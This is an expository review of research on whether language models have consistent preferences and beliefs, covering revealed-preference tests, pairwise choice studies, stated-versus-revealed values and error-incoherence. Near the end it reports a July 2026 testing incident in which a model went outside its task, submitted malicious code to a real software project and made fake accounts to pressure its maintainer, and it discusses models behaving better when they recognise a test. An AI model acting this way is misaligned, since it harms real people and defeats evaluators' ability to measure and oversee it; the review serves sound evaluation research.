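The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. An agent reveals that it likes one bundle at least as much as another when it buys the first but could have afforded the second. GARP requires that if a chain of such choices leads from one bundle to another, the agent never buys the second at prices where the first would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them. If any reasonable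 utility function explains them, so does one that rises with the amount of each good and is concave, which roughly means that each extra unit adds less utility than the last.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly purchases fail, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we pretend that the agent had only a fraction of its budget when we work out which other bundles it could have afforded, and find the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. In the example each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction disappears once the fraction drops below 0.8, and the index is 0.8. An agent that satisfies GARP has an index of 1. (The reverse can fail when a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem, provided that the agent always spends its whole budget.)

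A model could have consistent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to act on its probabilities. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test that covers probabilities and preferences jointly. In their test, the goods are tickets that pay 1 in one state of the world, such as rain, and nothing otherwise. They proved that purchases of these tickets satisfy a certain condition exactly when one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money explain them all. The condition compares purchases so that the unknown probabilities cancel out. It then requires, roughly, that the agent doesn't buy more of what has become relatively more expensive.

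For example, suppose a rain ticket costs 1 and a dry ticket costs 2, and the model spends 10 on 3 rain tickets and 3.5 dry ones. When the prices swap, it spends 10 on 3.3 rain tickets and 3.4 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost 10.1 at the first prices, more than the model had. But the model bought more rain tickets after their price doubled and fewer dry tickets after theirs halved. No fixed probability of rain can explain this if each extra unit of money is worth less to the model than the last, so the model fails the joint test.

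### Noisy choices between pairs

Language models often give different answers to the same question, because the software that runs them picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities. A researcher who demanded perfect consistency would learn little from a model that changes its answer one time in twenty. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, following a bell curve. If outcomes x and y have averages μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the probability of choosing x over y is

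P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has average 1, y has average 0 and both have variance 0.5, the agent chooses x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. A third outcome with average −1 and the same variance would lose to x about 98% of the time. Researchers estimate the averages and variances from some of a model's choices and then check how well they predict the rest.

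A noisy utility function of this sort is partly built into language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that sampling a token from a network's output probabilities is mathematically the same as adding random noise to the network's score for each token and choosing the token with the highest total. Because each option has a score, the options within a single prompt always have a consistent ranking. A model has something like preferences only if its rankings are also consistent across prompts.

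### What a pass leaves open

If a model passes one of these tests, some objective fits the answers the experimenter collected. Andrews stresses that no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational by the same standard. But he warns that the objective could be terrible. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is consistent.

Two models can also pass while having different objectives. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments, and estimated how strongly each model avoids risk. One investment might have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a riskier one 14% and 40%. By their estimates, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (14B) would tend to choose the riskier investment and Mistral's Ministral 3 the safer one, although both models rank investments with hardly any cycles. Buchanan and Foster also trained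 a Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. So we can't predict which investments a model will choose just from knowing that it has a utility function over them.

An objective that fits one set of answers may also fail to fit another. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that a model which normally took any gamble with a higher expected value than the safe option stopped gambling when prompted to pretend to be mildly afraid. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role and testing for consistency within it. This is sensible, but the resulting utility function describes the model in that role, and we can't assume it applies in other roles.

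A test with few budgets can also be too easy to pass. Suppose an agent chooses at random, with every way of spending the whole budget equally likely, and faces only the two sets of prices in the fruit example. The two budget lines cross where the agent buys 3⅓ of each fruit. It violates GARP only if it buys fewer apples than that when apples are cheap and fewer pears than that when pears are cheap. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine, and an agent with no preferences passes 89% of the time. If we gave it ten separate pairs of budgets like these, it would pass all of them about 31% of the time, and with 25 pairs about 5%. If one budget in a pair contains the other, an agent that always spends its whole budget can't violate GARP.

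### Results for budgets and probabilities

In 2023 Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on budgets in four settings: risky investments, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every setting, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. However, the tests used only two goods and few budgets. Andrews accepts that they were powerful enough for their purpose, but notes that a model can answer far more questions than a human subject will sit through, and suggests that richer tests may catch more violations. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

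Models have done less well on probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a share and a date. Each model saw the share's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events involving the next day's return, with every question in a fresh session. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had an average sure loss of about 0.002 per unit staked. The least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, so on average at least one of its probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set consistent. Rounding can't explain either result, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding to four places causes a loss of at most 0.00005.

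The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but a user who compared forecasts with outcomes would see little difference between models whose sure losses differ by a factor of about a hundred.

Consistency also depended heavily on the questions and the wording. Sure losses rose when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two shares or several days together, which create more logical constraints for the answers to violate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase losses tenfold. GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent when told how often past returns had landed in each range, but much less consistent when told to count them itself and then apply its judgement, perhaps because its judgement varied between sessions.

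Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper pointed out in 2025 that an exploiter could use Dutch books and money pumps directly against language models. Andrews reports that the three also proposed correcting a model's answers afterwards to remove these weaknesses. The losses that Andrews and Sarkar calculate are hypothetical, because nobody traded with the models.

For the joint test, Andrews found no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's condition, or anything like it, to language models. He cites a related 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these did not fully account for the models' choices. The joint test could help us interpret a result from Tak and colleagues. They offered models a bet on drawing a red ball, either from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or from one whose mixture was unknown, and most models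 almost always chose the known urn. People often do the same. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it conflicts with expected utility. But an expected-utility maximiser who thought the unknown urn contained mostly black balls would also choose the known urn. If a model also preferred the known urn when betting on black, we could rule that explanation out.

### Results for pairwise choices

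Mazeika and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that language models have utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told the models to answer only "A" or "B". The models ranged from small ones to the largest available in early 2025.

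They next looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by sampling sets of three outcomes. If a model chose at random, a quarter of these sets would form cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Thurstonian utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its remaining choices better for larger models. As models got larger, the utility they assigned to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came closer to the average of its outcomes' utilities, as expected utility requires.

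Later studies have found similar patterns. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a replication with seven newer models, where fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally satisfied transitivity. In Buchanan and Foster's investment choices, eleven of the twelve models ranked more than 95% of sets of three options consistently, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so for 86%. All twelve favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts.

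These large departures from chance strongly suggest that a model's answers are related to each other. But they don't meet the theorem's requirement that there be no cycles at all, and an exploiter needs only one cycle. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 circular triads.

### Position bias

Many models favour an option because of where it appears in the list. Buchanan and Foster measured this by offering the same investment as both option A and option B. A model that gave each letter the same probability would score 1, and one that always picked the same letter would score 0. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

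It doesn't matter which of two identical options a model picks. But when the options differ, a strong position bias can override the model's preference, and averaging over the two orders can then make the model look indifferent. Suppose a model slightly prefers investment X to investment Y but strongly favors whichever is listed first. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities), let the preference for X be worth 1 and being listed first be worth 3.

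- With X first, the two effects add up to 4 in favour of X, and the model picks X 98% of the time.
- With X second, first place gives Y an advantage of 3 and the preference takes away 1. The model picks X only 12% of the time.

The average of the two rates is 55%, so an experimenter who pools the answers may conclude that the model barely prefers X. Without the position bias, it would have picked X 73% of the time. For a model that always picks the first option, the average is exactly 50%, the same as for an indifferent model, even though its answers are completely predictable.

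Buchanan and Foster correct for this by using log-odds instead of rates. They take the log-odds in favour of option A in each order, subtract one from the other and halve the result. Here option A has log-odds of 4 when it is X and 2 when it is Y, so the preference for X is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The correction assumes that being listed first adds the same amount to the log-odds for X as for Y. It is a good way to find out whether a model has an underlying preference, but a user will see the options in only one order and will get the biased choice.

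Other researchers treat the same behaviour differently. Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between all options. Tak and colleagues count any answer that changes with the order as a violation of completeness. They also found that one version of Olmo 3 appeared indifferent between the known and the unknown urn, but was mostly choosing by the order in which the urns appeared.

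Position bias doesn't explain the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. If their largest models had mostly picked the first option, the answers pooled across both orders would have resembled coin tosses, with far more cycles. But because of the pooling, when two outcomes have similar fitted utilities, we can't tell whether the model is indifferent between them or its answer depends on their order.

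Buchanan and Foster also tested whether adding a third investment that is worse than both of the others changes the odds between the original two. It should not if the models satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom about lotteries. They score this property from 0 to 1, and a single comparison gets 0.5 if the odds change by a factor of three. The models' averages ranged from 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1. Buchanan and Foster call this the weakest of the six properties they tested.

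A model that tossed a fair coin every time would get a perfect 1, both here and in the test with identical options, so these scores favor models with weak preferences. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly each model's log-odds respond to the value of an investment. Among the seven models whose internal scores they could read directly, the ranking on irrelevant alternatives is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by strength of response. Gemma 4 responds about forty times as strongly as the smaller Llama 3.1. We shouldn't conclude from the test scores that the Llama model better approximates a rational agent.

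### Why other experiments find less consistency

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion using 100 of the same outcomes as Mazeika and colleagues. They created three better and three worse versions of each outcome. When choosing between two versions of the same outcome, models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then compared each version with 30 other statements. A model that prefers an outcome to one of these statements should also prefer an improved version of that outcome, so the rate at which it picks the outcome should never fall as the versions get better. On average across 16 configurations of models, only 59.5% of the sequences of versions met this condition. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80%.

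This can be true even though fewer than 1% of triads are circular, partly because of how the sequences are scored. Each sequence has seven versions, and it fails if the rate falls between any two neighbours. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a fall, about 60% of sequences would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. Neighbouring versions are also much more alike than three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500, so their order is easier to get wrong. Overall, the rates did mostly rise, and a curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of their variation.

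Random sampling seems unlikely to have produced most of these falls, because Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time and found that most rates were close to 0 or 1. Noise could cause many falls if the rates were closer to the middle. For example, if a model's true rates for two neighbouring versions were 50% and 55%, the better version would come out lower about a third of the time with 20 trials each.

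The strict test also favours decisive models, since a rate that stays at 1 through all seven versions passes. Ajayi and colleagues included one model that was only pretrained, GLM-4.5 Base, and took its rates directly from its token probabilities, so even a tiny fall counted against it. It passed the strict test only 10% of the time, the worst result of any model, but its rates were as close to a steadily rising curve as those of the best models. Its failure probably reflects the measure more than its preferences. The choice of measure may also explain why the Llama study found violations of transitivity only in the chat and instruction-tuned versions, since its statistical method allows for noise.

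Scoring doesn't fully explain models' choices, though. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared seven models' choices with those that any single ranking could produce if the noise had the same distribution for every item. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. On every task, every model's choices departed from a single noisy ranking, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of options fixed.

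The more flexible Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, so it could account for some of these departures. But it can't produce cycles in which each option beats the next more than half the time, and Chawla and colleagues found some of these cycles too. GPT-OSS-20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

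Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. If it ranked three options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third and C, A, B the rest, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, even though each answer came from a consistent ranking. The same paradox can arise when a group votes. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did, and Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings as different systems of value learned from many authors.

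The factual tasks make that interpretation doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 (14B) needed about four rankings to account for its answers about half-lives, where values play no part, so several rankings may only reflect several ways of guessing. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4's choices about whom the car should kill, a single ranking carried nearly all the weight. Whether one utility function is enough seems to depend on both the model and the task.

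### Reasoning, scale and subject matter

Reasoning before answering often makes models more consistent. Tak and colleagues found that models that reasoned satisfied the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often than models that didn't. Ajayi and colleagues found the same for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. With reasoning, the smallest rose from 25% to 58% on the strict test, the middle one from 54% to 74% and the largest from 41% to 59%. Size mattered less, since the middle model scored higher than the largest with or without reasoning. But Claude Opus 4.6 gained only four percentage points from reasoning, and GLM-4.5 lost nine.

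Some of the improvement that Tak and colleagues found may have little to do with preferences. In the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain. For example, a model had to choose between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Given that instruction, the first option is correct, and a model that picks the second has misread the question or made an arithmetic error. Reasoning should reduce such errors whether or not the model has preferences. The tests of completeness and transitivity mostly didn't specify a goal, so they are better evidence about preferences.

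The subject matter also makes a large difference. On the strict test, reasoning models averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species, but 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which are greater on religion than on whether to protect life. If so, models should behave more like utility maximisers on questions where people largely agree than on contested questions of value.

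Models may also behave differently on problems with a right answer than on matters of taste. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, which covers many experiments first designed to reveal human biases, reports that larger and more advanced models often answer rationally on tasks about beliefs but become more like humans on tasks about preferences. Since people often violate expected utility, a more capable model could move further from the axioms on some tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models come closer to expected utility, unless the type of task matters a great deal.

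The form of the question can also affect a model's answers when it estimates someone else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. A person who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should need at least $10 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. A ranking can be quite stable even if the numbers attached to it are not, but calculating expected utility requires the numbers.

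### Forced choices and missing preferences

Most of these experiments can't test completeness, the axiom that matters most in the dispute about exploitation. When Mazeika and colleagues tell a model to answer only "A" or "B", it has to pick one even if it has no preference. They take larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that can't compare two careers may still pick one without hesitation when it has to. Tak and colleagues allowed the answer "Indifferent", but being indifferent is different from being unable to compare. Buchanan and Foster count a model as complete if it answers only with the letters offered, which mainly shows that it can follow instructions.

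Missing preferences could explain some of the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found. They describe a model that prefers A to B, and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A, and call its preferences intransitive. The model may instead have no preference between B and either version of A. Forced to choose, it might then pick A over B one time and B over the improved A another time without contradicting any preference it has. Such a model would have no utility function, but nobody could use these choices to pump money out of it if it remembered what it had turned down. The experiments can't distinguish it from a model with circular preferences, because each question comes in a fresh session, where the model has no earlier choices to remember.

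## Do a model's measured preferences predict what it does?

People usually measure a language model's preferences, such as whether it would rather save ten pandas or fund a school, to forecast what it will do when it writes, gives advice or works on its own. A utility function fitted to the model's answers about pairs of outcomes summarises those answers. To forecast behaviour in other tasks with it, we have to assume that the same utilities govern that behaviour.

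Expected utility theory makes this assumption testable. Suppose a model can help bring about an outcome with utility u, where failure has utility 0. Extra effort raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 but lowers the model's utility by 0.1. An expected-utility maximiser makes the extra effort if 0.2 × u is more than 0.1, so it works hard for an outcome with utility 2 but not for one with utility 0.2. If a model ranks the first outcome far above the second but works equally hard for both, the ranking may have no influence on its work. Or one of the other numbers may be wrong, because effort doesn't lower the model's utility or because the model doesn't believe its effort affects the outcome.

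### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. The utilities they fitted had predicted seven models' choices between outcomes with 94% accuracy. They gave these models four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt presented the task as a competition and named an outcome a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won, such as saving a number of people of a certain nationality from a terminal illness.

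For every task, each model wrote pairs of texts. One prompt in each pair offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which text was better, without seeing which outcomes had been offered. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome was judged better 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

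Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the experiment could have detected an effect, since a null result would otherwise mean little.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the text from the first prompt won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plain request for effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
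| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The request for effort made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also lengthened the incident reports by about 66 words, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two. So the models could write better than they normally did, and the judges could tell when they had.

Bigger gaps in utility didn't produce more wins, and models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than with nothing at stake, so the problem probably wasn't that the preferred outcomes were too unattractive. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The models also weren't already doing their best for every outcome, because texts written in response to a request for effort had easily beaten those from the ordinary prompt, while texts written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with it.

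This is good evidence that the fitted utilities did not motivate these models to write better, although the confidence interval leaves room for a small effect. It is weaker evidence that the models have no goals, because they may not have believed the sponsor was real. The result for harmful causes doesn't rule out that explanation, since developers train models not to help with such causes, and the wording alone may trigger the trained response. Developers also train models to do good work whatever it is for, so a model with strong preferences might express them in some other way. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

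They conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right if the concern is the quality of a model's writing. But a model that values some nationalities above others could still act on that ranking if a user asked it to divide up an aid budget. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore predict behavior best on tasks that resemble the choices they were fitted to.

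### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

Other researchers compare the values a model endorses in the abstract with the choices it makes in described situations. They call these stated and revealed preferences, although the "revealed" preference is usually still the model's answer to a question about what to do.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the measured preferences of 24 models with their choices in dilemmas. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often the model chose each one. They made a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

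The correlation depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. When models always had to choose a side, the correlation varied widely between models. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, it rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1. But when they could give these answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

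Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, which helps explain both changes. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. Dropping these removes comparisons where a forced choice would have been nearly arbitrary, so the remaining answers better predict what the models choose in the dilemmas. But some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma. If a model is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 are left to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero may then reflect a lack of data more than a conflict between the model's values and its choices.

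"Depends" can also be a rational answer. Utility functions rank outcomes, and whether privacy should take priority over truthfulness depends on how much of each is at stake. A model could rank every outcome and still have no general ranking of values. So a low correlation doesn't show that a model lacks a utility function, but it means we can't predict the model's choices from a list of its values.

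We also can't reliably make a model follow its own stated ranking. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's ranking in its system prompt (its standing instructions) and gave it the dilemmas again. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many, including the Claude models, followed it less closely.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Predicting what an agent will do also requires knowing its beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they report. They gave models information about a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had an illness. In a separate session, they asked the models to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer.

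If the reported probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition, its decisions should add nothing. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses 40 as ill and 60 as healthy. If it acted only on the probability, about 30% of each group should be ill. If 20 of the 40 are ill, and only 10 of the 60, the model's decisions contain information missing from its reported probabilities. This test requires no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

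Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four medical tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about who was ill that the reported probabilities did not, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at the higher level of reasoning. Models were also generally more inclined to diagnose illness as their reported probability rose. The one clear exception was Llama on children with fever.

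Some of the mismatch may be noise. A model that assesses the same patient in two separate sessions may reach slightly different conclusions. The second assessment then adds information even if the model acts on its beliefs both times. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for this by treating every answer as a noisy sign of a single hidden belief. They asked models 16 questions about each case, inferred the belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The cases concerned screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments.

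This worked well for the most capable models. The inferred beliefs correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted their statistical model to two of the subject areas and applied it to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results are the best evidence so far that something measured in one task carries over to others, but they concern beliefs about yes-or-no questions of fact rather than goals. Even a good estimate of a model's beliefs doesn't show what it will do with them. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a second study by Yamin and colleagues found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting those a user specifies.

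### From choice tests to games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts compared two measures of preferences in three models: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They gave the models 15 choice tests, many of them established in economics and psychology, and had them play three games with a scripted partner. From the tests and the games separately, they estimated how much weight each model put on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome.

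In the choice tests, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. This difference can reverse a prediction about one of the games, in which players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 to the player and 0.8 to the partner, and ignore inequality and the environment. A player who weighs both payoffs equally values contributing a token at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and keeping it at 0.5, so they contribute it. A player who cares only about their own payoff values contributing it at 0.4 and keeping it at 1, so they keep it.

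Even in the last round of this game, Muse and Qwen earned much more for themselves than the choice tests predicted, and left their partners with much less. Gemma showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Short-sighted planning can't fully explain the difference, because in the last round there was nothing left to plan for.

Estimates from one game were a better guide to the others. Abels and colleagues also prompted the models to adopt different priorities. A statistical model fitted to choices in one game generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the language model followed its instructions perfectly. But the fitted model included habits, such as repeating the previous move, as well as preferences. The games were also similar in form. In each round, the language model picked a number from 0 to 10, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule.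 Even so, some estimates changed a lot between games. Models told to care only about the environment put an average weight of 0.985 on it in one game and 0.423 in another.

To forecast what a model will do in a task, we should measure its preferences in a task as similar as possible. This makes it hard to forecast behaviour in situations that nobody can safely set up in advance.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

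Even within a single task, a model may do different things on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from this kind of inconsistency. Statisticians divide average squared error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

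error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors)

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means that its errors are entirely inconsistent. (For multiple-choice questions they replace squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.)

Suppose two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 20. The smaller model answers 23 half the time and 29 the other half, and the larger one answers 19 or 23.

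| | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 26 | 36 | 9 | 45 | 20% |
| Larger model | 21 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less. Its error-incoherence is four times as high only because its bias has shrunk faster than its variance. A rise in this measure therefore doesn't mean a model has become more erratic.

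Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. But setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for most models, so we can't conclude that letting a model think for longer makes it less coherent. Long reasoning may partly be a sign that an attempt is going badly.

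The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

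Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes well beyond what they measured. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception, not a bad goal, so low bias on such questions is little evidence of whether a model has bad goals. They themselves warn that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink.

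The measure also treats rare misbehaviour as incoherent, however purposeful it is. If an attempt scores 1 when the model does something harmful and 0 when it doesn't, and the probability of harm is p, then the average score is p. Bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is p, so error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that carries out careful sabotage in one run out of 100 therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, almost the same as a model that fails at random.

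### The July incident and its replay

A real example occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off (*Incident Report*, 2026). The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

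If we score the 43 runs as 0 or 1, error-incoherence is 34/43, or 79%. Yet in the worst run, the model kept working toward a clear purpose.

AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation and asked the model about its targets. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It also reports that telling the model the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

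A questionnaire about harm would have given a misleading prediction here. What the attacks reveal about the model's preferences is less clear. The model may have given avoiding harm little weight compared with completing the task, or it may not have used what it knew about harm unless someone asked. It may also have believed its targets weren't real, since it frequently reasoned that they were part of the simulation. In that case, the attacks don't show that it would attack someone it knew to be real.

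The replay can't fully separate these explanations, because its targets really were simulated and a model told that they were real had some reason for doubt. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's justifications for thinking its targets simulated were invalid, and in the original incident the targets were real.

### When a model recognises a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make tests understate or overstate how often it will misbehave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of tests and 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 2% of tests and 9.5% of real tasks. Suppose a second model has the same suspicions but misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes for tests and never in those it believes are real. It will misbehave in 8% of tests and 0.5% of real tasks.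 The first model therefore misbehaves a quarter as often as the second in tests but 19 times as often in real use.

More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2% and the 8% more precisely. Evaluators can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare how it behaves when it makes them with how it behaves when it doesn't. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tests it recognises may differ in other ways from those it doesn't.

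In the replay, AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training should also reduce attacks in real use, but models that held back because they recognized a test might still attack outside it.

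Many preference experiments are even easier to recognise as tests. People outside a laboratory rarely ask a model to answer "A" or "B" when A saves 60 pandas, or offer to fund medical care if the model's essay wins. Models may treat these outcomes as hypothetical, which could be one reason the utilities fitted to their choices predict so little of their other behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible when the model has no good reason to think it is in a simulation, because it can mistake real people for simulated ones, as it did in July.

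## Do theorems about seeking power apply to trained systems?

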